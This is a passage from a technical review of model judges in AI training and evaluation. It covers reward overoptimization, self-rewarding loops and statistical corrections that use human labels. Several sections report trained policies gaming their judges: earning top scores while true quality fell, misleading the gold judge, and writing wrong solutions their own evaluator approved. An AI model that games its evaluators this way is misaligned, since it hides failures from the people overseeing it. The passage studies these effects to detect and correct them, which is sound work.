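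Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined. They also note that a limit on the reward prevents this failure. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 has such a limit, but a policy can still learn to get a 10 for bad answers.

Quality can also fall when the judge's errors are normal but larger on wrong answers than on right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If wrong answers have the lower average score but the wider spread, right answers tend to win when N is small and wrong ones when N is large. A rough estimate of the point where wrong answers catch up is

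N = exp( (difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

For example, suppose a judge's scores average 1 for right answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 for wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The judge then prefers the right answer in 73 percent of pairs, and wrong answers catch up at about 260 samples. A second judge with the same averages but a standard deviation of 1.16 for both kinds of answer would also be right on 73 percent of pairs, so the usual pairwise test wouldn't distinguish it from the first. But its picks would keep improving as the number of samples grew.

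An agreement test averages over ordinary answers, but selection depends on the highest-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues note that when the best of 64 answers is selected, half of the selected answers come from the top 1 percent of scores. A judge could be badly wrong about that 1 percent and still score almost as well on the test. Gui and colleagues checked how often this happens on problems with known answers, using 65 combinations of task and reward model. Choosing from more answers rarely made the results worse, and did so only in code generation. But they had only 32 answers per prompt, so they could have missed declines that appear only with more answers.

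### Similar agreement, different policies

Reinforcement learning searches much harder for high-scoring answers than best-of-32 sampling does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's agreement score predicts what happens when a policy is trained against that judge.

They followed Gao and colleagues' design but used model judges throughout. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then training with a reward for matching its scores. They trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold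 judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. A drift penalty didn't prevent the fall either. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both the judge's scores and the gold scores rose.

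The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set of 738 examples, shown in the table as Krippendorff's alpha, did not predict this difference.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 0.897 | fell |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | fell |
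| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | rose |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | rose |

Gold scores fell when the model was trained with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table, and rose with the judge that had the lowest. Two reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, 0.860 and 0.859, but led to opposite results. A developer who chose the judge with the best test score, as most developers do, would have picked one that led to falling gold scores.

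One likely reason is that the test set contained answers from ordinary models, while the policies soon wrote answers unlike any of them. Two judges that agree on familiar answers can still disagree completely on unfamiliar ones.

The policies trained with reasoning judges earned their rising gold scores partly by misleading the judges, including the gold judge. One of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, also scored 89.6 percent on the creative writing part of the public benchmark Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model, scored 85.2 percent.

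A gold judge is therefore also a simulation of human judgment, with weaknesses of its own. Its scores revealed the failure of the non-reasoning judges because their weaknesses were different. The successful reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's reasoning and may have picked up some of its weaknesses. If so, a policy that learned to exploit a weakness in one of these judges would often have exploited one in the gold judge as well. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

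### Models that train on their own verdicts

In some training loops, the policy is its own judge. The best-known example is Yuan and colleagues' *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself and trains on the resulting preferences. The improved model then repeats the process. This approach is attractive because the judge can improve along with the policy and nobody has to collect new labels.

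Such a loop can work for a while, because a model may recognize a good answer more reliably than it writes one. Lee and colleagues found that a model improved when they trained it on scores from a copy of itself. But the loop brings in no outside information, so nothing in it corrects the model's errors about what makes an answer good.

Repeated rounds of training make this worse if drift is measured from the previous round's model instead of the original. Suppose a model wrongly gives overconfident answers higher scores, and 30 percent of its own answers are overconfident at the start. If each round doubles the odds of an overconfident answer, the share rises to 46 percent after one round, 63 percent after two and 77 percent after three. No single increase looks drastic, and the model rates the result favorably after every round.

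In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model answered reasoning problems, and its reward came from its own replies to questions about those answers. Accuracy improved strongly at first. When the researchers kept training well beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve.

Stopping training early avoids the collapse but doesn't fix the weakness. Giving the evaluator correct answers for a small share of the prompts worked better. Training remained stable when the evaluator had answers for 10 percent of the prompts, and even when it had them for only 1 percent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar remedy for a model that predicts what an AI agent will observe after acting. The model had learned to exploit its judge's biases, so the developers based part of the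 reward on fixed rules that the judge couldn't influence.

Creative writing has few such checks. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), story-writing models trained directly on their own verification signal began to insert stray non-English text. A repetition score rose from 11.5 for the original model to 13.6 after ordinary rubric training, but was 7.5 with the paper's own method, which uses pairwise rewards and a planned sequence of rubrics.

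A model can drift this way even without training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its output in response to another's evaluations. The scores could keep rising while the true quality of the output fell.

### Why a similar judge can hide the damage

Developers often test a trained policy with another model judge. If that judge shares errors with the one used in training, it will also overrate some of the policy's outputs.

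In the best-of-16 example, the selected answer was 1.24 standard deviations better than average, but the judge that selected it overrated it by a further 1.29. A second judge with independent errors would on average score it correctly, at 1.24. If the second judge's errors were equally large but had a correlation of 0.56 with the first judge's, it would on average score the answer at about 1.96, overstating the improvement by nearly 60 percent. Hossain and colleagues found that correlation for three frontier judges, but they measured right and wrong verdicts, not scores, so this calculation is only an illustration. Preference leakage can add to the overstatement when the test judge is related to a model that supplied the training data.

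A stronger judge from another model family can reveal some of these errors. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies learned to get higher scores from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge by writing overlong, repetitive replies. The researchers filtered out some of this behavior and added a reward based on length, but the policies learned other ways to raise their scores. All of these methods worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. But the Arena-Hard result shows that this safeguard can fail, since GPT-4.1 was not used to train that policy either.

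Developers can also look for new faults during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model periodically read the policy's recent answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge then applied the penalties to every answer. In counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could run longer and gave better results. The method still depends on a language model to notice the faults, so it could miss any that this model shares with the reward model.

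The collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* was easy to see because the problems had known answers. If the task had been giving advice or writing stories, and the model itself had supplied the only measurements, the same training run would have looked like steady progress.

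## Correcting model judges with human labels

Human labels can show whether a rising judge score reflects better answers, but labeling every answer would eliminate the savings from using a model judge. Developers can instead have people label a small sample and use those labels to correct the judge's results on the rest.

An agreement rate measures how often a judge errs but not in which direction, so the human-labeled sample has to show the direction too. If a judge disagrees with people on 10 of 100 pairs, it may have given a chatbot ten undeserved wins, ten undeserved losses or five of each. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that 90 percent agreement guarantees the correct order for two models only if their true scores are more than 20 points apart.

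### Correcting an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, devised a correction for scientists who have many cheap predictions and few trusted measurements, for example in astronomy or the study of proteins. Applied to a model judge, it is

corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labeled set

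Suppose a judge compares a chatbot with a rival on 10,000 pairs and finds that the chatbot wins 62 percent of the time. People and the judge then both assess another 400 pairs. On these, the chatbot's win rate is 61 percent according to the judge and 55 percent according to people. The judge overstates the win rate by 6 points on the labeled pairs, so the corrected win rate for the 10,000 pairs is 62 − 6 = 56 percent.

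The judge's own figure of 62 percent has a margin of error of only about 1 point, because it comes from 10,000 pairs. That margin covers the luck of which pairs were in the set but not the judge's bias. The 95 percent margin for the corrected figure includes both:

±1.96 × √(variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N)

Here n is the number of labeled pairs and N is the number of unlabeled ones. If people and the judge disagree on 20 percent of the labeled pairs, the margin of error is 4.4 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.9 points, so the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 480 human labels.

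The plain correction gives the judge full weight, even if it is a poor guide to human verdicts. A later version mixes the corrected average with the ordinary human average, giving them weights of λ and 1 − λ. The most precise mixture uses

λ = covariance of human and judge / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judge)

In this example λ is 0.58, and the result is about as precise as one from 600 human labels. The last column of the table shows the results if people and the judge disagree on 30 percent of the pairs instead of 20.

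| Method | Estimated win rate | Margin of error | Equivalent human labels | Equivalent at 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 55.0% | ±4.9 points | 400 | 400 |
| Plain correction | 56.0% | ±4.4 points | 480 | 320 |
| Weighted correction | 55.6% | ±4.0 points | 600 | 470 |

When a judge disagrees with people on 30 percent of comparisons, the plain correction is worse than using the human labels alone. That much disagreement is realistic, since GPT-4 and people agreed on only about 70 percent of MT-Bench pairs, excluding ties, when the two chatbots were similarly good. The best weighting of the judge's labels can't do worse than human labels alone, but a developer has to estimate that weighting from the data.

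The method assumes nothing about how the judge works, but it does assume that the labeled and unlabeled pairs come from the same source. A developer should therefore choose the 400 pairs at random and not pick the hard ones. The judge must also be independent of the labeled pairs. If the developer rewrote the prompt until the judge did well on those 400, the judge would look more accurate on them than on other pairs, and the correction would probably be too small.

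*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. The margins above rely on an approximation that works better with hundreds of labels than with a few dozen. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examines smaller samples, using simulations and real judge data in which people label 5 to 40 percent of the items, and at least 15.

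### The factor-of-two bound

A cleverer formula can't improve much on the weighted correction. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is the most precise method possible under four assumptions:

- People and the judge each give every answer a 1 or a 0.
- The labeled answers are a random sample.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average whatever errors the judge makes.
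- The method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the questions.

Three numbers then describe the whole situation: the model's true score, the chance that the judge passes a good answer, and the chance that it fails a bad one. The proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result that limits how precisely any unbiased method can estimate an unknown quantity. The weighted correction reaches this limit. It can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

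1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. In the example ρ² is about 0.35, so even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would make the 400 labels worth only about 620.

The main theorem covers a judge that is no better than the model it grades, meaning that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the model gives a good answer. If the model is right on 90 percent of questions, for example, the judge's verdicts are right on 50 to 90 percent of the model's answers. For any such judge, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

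To prove this, Dorner and colleagues write ρ² in terms of the three numbers and check every point where it could be highest. The best case is a judge that rejects every bad answer and is exactly as accurate as the model. Suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones. A judge with the same accuracy makes 100 mistakes, so if it rejects all 100 bad answers, it also rejects 100 good ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the human labels give as precise an estimate as 1.8 times as many would without the judge. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, this factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

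Using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by much less if the judge passes every bad answer. This can happen on yes-or-no questions when the judge grades against its own answers and the model is right wherever the judge is right. Whenever the model is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and because there are only two options, they give the same wrong answer and the judge passes it. The judge then increases the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1.125, so 400 labels with the judge are equivalent to at most 450 without it.

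High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model gives good answers 90 percent of the time, a judge that passes 90 percent of answers at random will agree with the truth on 82 percent of them, and its average score will be correct. But its verdicts have no correlation with the truth, so they add no information to the human labels.

### Where the bound does not apply

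The worked example falls outside the theorem because the judge agrees with people on 80 percent of pairs, while the chatbot wins only 55 percent. Dorner and colleagues also give a looser bound for better judges. If the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, with ε no greater than 1, each human label can be worth up to 2/ε labels. A judge with half the model's error rate could, at best, cut the labels needed to a quarter. In the worked example this bound is 4.5, but the actual correlation gives a factor of only about 1.55.

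Larger savings are most plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have plenty of data for training a specialized judge. The theorem also doesn't cover weak models, which many companies use because they are cheap. Sampling some kinds of question more heavily might help as well, since a judge that is worse than the model overall may be better on some subjects.

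Dorner and colleagues tested how much these exceptions matter, using models from 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used the judge's answers as the answer key. The factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, it came close to 2 for some chatbots but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it stayed below 2 when the judge graded a stronger model. When Claude graded the weaker GPT-4 separately on each of MMLU's 57 subjects, the factor exceeded 2 on only six.

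Halving the number of labels can still save a lot of money when each one takes an expert an hour. But if evaluating a new model requires 1,000 labels, a judge no better than that model can't reduce the number to 100.

### Borrowing labels from other models

The bound treats the judge's errors on each new model as unknown until people label some of that model's answers. If a judge makes similar errors on many models, human labels on earlier models' answers can help correct its scores for a new one.

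*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, a project by AICET at the National University of Singapore, tested this idea on feedback for students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. They recognized valid feedback more than 96 percent of the time but invalid feedback less than 25 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy looked good because most of the feedback was valid.

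A lenient judge gives similar scores to models of very different quality. Suppose it passes 96 percent of valid feedback and 75 percent of invalid feedback. A model whose feedback is 90 percent valid will score 93.9 percent, and one whose feedback is 70 percent valid will score 89.7 percent, so a 20-point difference in quality shrinks to a 4.2-point difference in score.

If a developer knows both pass rates, simple algebra recovers the true share:

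true share = (judge's score − pass rate for invalid) / (pass rate for valid − pass rate for invalid)

For the weaker model, this gives (0.897 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75) = 0.70. AICET used a regression to estimate each judge's rates from human-labeled datasets, then applied those rates to a new model. With five labeled datasets, the largest error in a model's estimated quality was 1.2 percentage points. The labeling took about 200 hours.

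Simpler ways of pooling the 14 judges' verdicts did less well. A majority vote had a maximum error of 14.8 points, because most of the judges were too lenient. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges voted against it cut the maximum error to 2.8 points. That threshold suits judges that rarely vote against feedback, but stricter judges would probably need a different one.

The 1.2-point error is impressive, but people had labeled feedback from only six of the models, which left few for testing. The correction also depends on the judge's pass rates staying the same, and a better model may well make subtler mistakes that the judge passes more often. When the judge is lenient, even a small change in these rates can cause a large error. If the judge passed 80 percent of the weaker model's mistakes instead of 75 because they were slightly harder to spot, the formula would put that model's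 true share at 77 percent instead of 70.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let those rates vary between kinds of answer. This helps if, for example, a judge is reliable on short answers but lenient on long ones.

Correcting for a single feature such as length can backfire when that feature is correlated with real quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated a judge picking the best few items from a pool. In the standard setup, correction helped when the correlation between the feature and true quality was below 0.50 and hurt when it was higher. That threshold fell to 0.22 when the judge's bias was small, since there was less to gain from removing it.

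The paper proposes using 40 trusted labels to decide whether to correct the judge at all. It prices all 40 at 14 cents and finds that a cheap judge with this check costs less than a frontier judge, which costs 28 cents per pool. But human labels cost far more than a third of a cent each. At $1 per label, the cheap judge with this check would save money only after about 150 pools.

### Passing uncertain pairs to people

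Correcting an average doesn't reveal which individual verdicts are wrong. A developer who needs reliable verdicts on particular pairs can keep the verdicts the judge is confident about and send the remaining pairs to people.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method for deciding how confident a model judge must be for its verdict to be accepted. The developer chooses a target, such as 85 percent agreement with people, and the method uses a few hundred human-labeled pairs to find a confidence threshold. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, each time calculating the highest plausible value of the true disagreement rate. It stops before that value passes 15 percent.

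Suppose 100 labeled pairs are above a high threshold and the judge is wrong on 5 of them. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as 9 percent, which is below the target of 15 percent, so the threshold can come down. At a lower threshold, 300 pairs qualify and the judge is wrong on 36, or 12 percent. The plausible maximum is now just under 15 percent, so this is about as low as the threshold can go. With the settings that Jung and colleagues used, a threshold chosen this way meets the target at least 90 percent of the time.

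The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a bad measure leaves few pairs above the threshold. Judges tend to be overconfident about whether people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each judge five times, with a different set of five example preferences each time, and averaged its probabilities. On AlpacaEval, this cut the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 to 10 percentage points.

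One system used cheaper judges first. Mistral 7B assessed each pair, and if its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78 percent of all pairs. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the three judges gave verdicts on 63.2 percent of pairs and met the target in 91.0 percent of 1,000 random trials. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5 percent of those verdicts.

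Prompting each judge five times made this system 2.8 times as expensive as running GPT-4 once on every pair. Prompting each judge once cost about a third less than GPT-4 and still covered 60.9 percent of pairs, so the extra prompts added little.

Jung and colleagues left the uncertain pairs without a verdict, which can distort a win rate. If the judges assess 63 of every 100 pairs, and a chatbot wins 60 percent of those but only 45 percent of the rest, its true win rate is about 54 percent, not 60. Sending the uncertain pairs to people avoids this, but would take about 3,700 human labels for 10,000 pairs. For estimating an average, it is far cheaper to have people label 400 random pairs and use those labels to correct the judges' estimate.

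One person's verdict may not settle a pair that the model judges left undecided. On these pairs, an average of 82 percent of raters chose the majority answer, compared with 90 percent on the others. Some of them need several raters or a clearer standard. The method also leaves some confident mistakes uncorrected, because the target only limits how common they are.

### Choosing which training pairs people label

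Training data raises a different problem, since a label is useful only if it improves the model trained on it. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes the research institute Ai2's method for choosing which preference pairs people label and which a language model labels.

The researchers built the MultiPref dataset by collecting human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs of answers. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and scored each model on RewardBench. They then fit a regression to predict that score from the kinds of pairs that people had labeled, such as those with long prompts or very similar answers. This let them compare many mixtures and pick the most promising without training a reward model on each.

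On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37 percent human labels beat human labels alone. The researchers found similar patterns on three other datasets, including Chatbot Arena and AlpacaFarm. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from combining human and AI labels in the one setup they tested, but they did not choose which pairs people should label. RewardBench was both the target of the regression and the final test, so the chosen mixture may suit that benchmark better than it suits real users.

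Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the model. A rule that sends people the hardest pairs could therefore waste much of the budget.

### Validating a judge before use

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone relies on a model judge:

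1. Report a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times, with randomness turned down to zero and no reuse of stored responses.
4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If the judge's repeatability is above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

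Each check detects problems that the others miss. For example, Qwen 3 8B would fail the fifth check, while Llama 3.3 70B would pass it but do badly on the correctness benchmark in the fourth.

The protocol sets no minimum kappa, so a developer must decide how much agreement is enough, for instance with the alternative annotator test. It also uses public benchmarks, and a judge that does well on them may fail on a company's own legal or medical questions. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update models without notice, so a judge that passed may later behave differently.

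*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the human labels. If experts can't agree on what a passing answer looks like, a judge has no stable standard to match. The guide also suggests changing answers in controlled ways to see whether the judge's verdict changes when it should, and using pass-or-fail labels when the decision is whether to release. Anything a program can observe exactly, such as whether code passes its tests, shouldn't go to a model judge.

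### When the policy changes

A correction describes the judge's errors on a particular set of answers. Training a policy against the judge shifts the answers toward those the judge overrates.

Suppose 10 percent of a policy's answers make confident but unsupported claims. The judge passes 90 percent of these and people pass 30 percent, while both pass 60 percent of the other answers. The judge's average is then 63 percent and the human average is 57 percent, so the correction subtracts 6 points from the judge's average. Suppose training against the judge then raises the share of answers with unsupported claims to half. The judge's average rises to 75 percent. With the old correction, the score appears to have risen from 57 to 69 percent, but the human average has fallen to 45 percent.

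Subtracting the same 6 points from every reward during training wouldn't help either, because the differences between scores wouldn't change. To affect the training, a correction would have to lower the scores of the unsupported claims in particular, which requires knowing that the judge overrates them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some cases in which the labeled and unlabeled data differ. In this example, a developer who could recognize answers with unsupported claims could give those answers more weight in the old sample, to match their share of the new answers. But reweighting can't correct for kinds of answers missing from the old sample, and training can produce new kinds.

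Jung and colleagues tested their threshold on chatbots that were not in the labeled data, and it still met the target more than 90 percent of the time. That is encouraging for evaluating a new chatbot, but the test didn't include chatbots trained to score well with these judges. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, which is that judges may have to grade newer models than the ones they learned from.

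The safest remedy is to have people label a fresh random sample of the policy's answers at intervals during training. A growing gap between human and judge verdicts on these samples is also a direct warning sign of overoptimization. In the example, the gap grows from 6 points to 30.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. The corrected average is unbiased in the sense that it matches, on average, the result of having the same people label every answer. If those people make systematic mistakes, the correction can make a good judge's estimate less accurate.

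Suppose 80 percent of a model's programs work, and a judge classifies every program correctly. Human reviewers pass all the working programs but also half of the faulty ones, so they pass 90 percent in total. Correcting the judge with the reviewers' labels would raise its accurate estimate of 80 percent to 90 percent. More labels from the same reviewers would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 10 points too high.

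Even random mistakes can shift an average. If 80 of 100 programs work, and reviewers misjudge 10 percent of the working programs and 10 percent of the broken ones, they will wrongly fail 8 programs and wrongly pass 2. They will therefore pass 74 programs instead of 80.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points to known human weaknesses, such as deferring to apparent authority and failing to notice false information. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that five experts may share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject, so agreement among experts does not prove them right.

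A correction needs only a few hundred labels, so a developer can afford to improve them, for example by giving reviewers more time, letting them run the code or hiring specialists. Cheap labels from crowdworkers can't replace these, because the factor-of-two bound applies to any imperfect rater, human or model. If the majority verdict of a group of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model they are grading, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many crowdworkers the developer hires.
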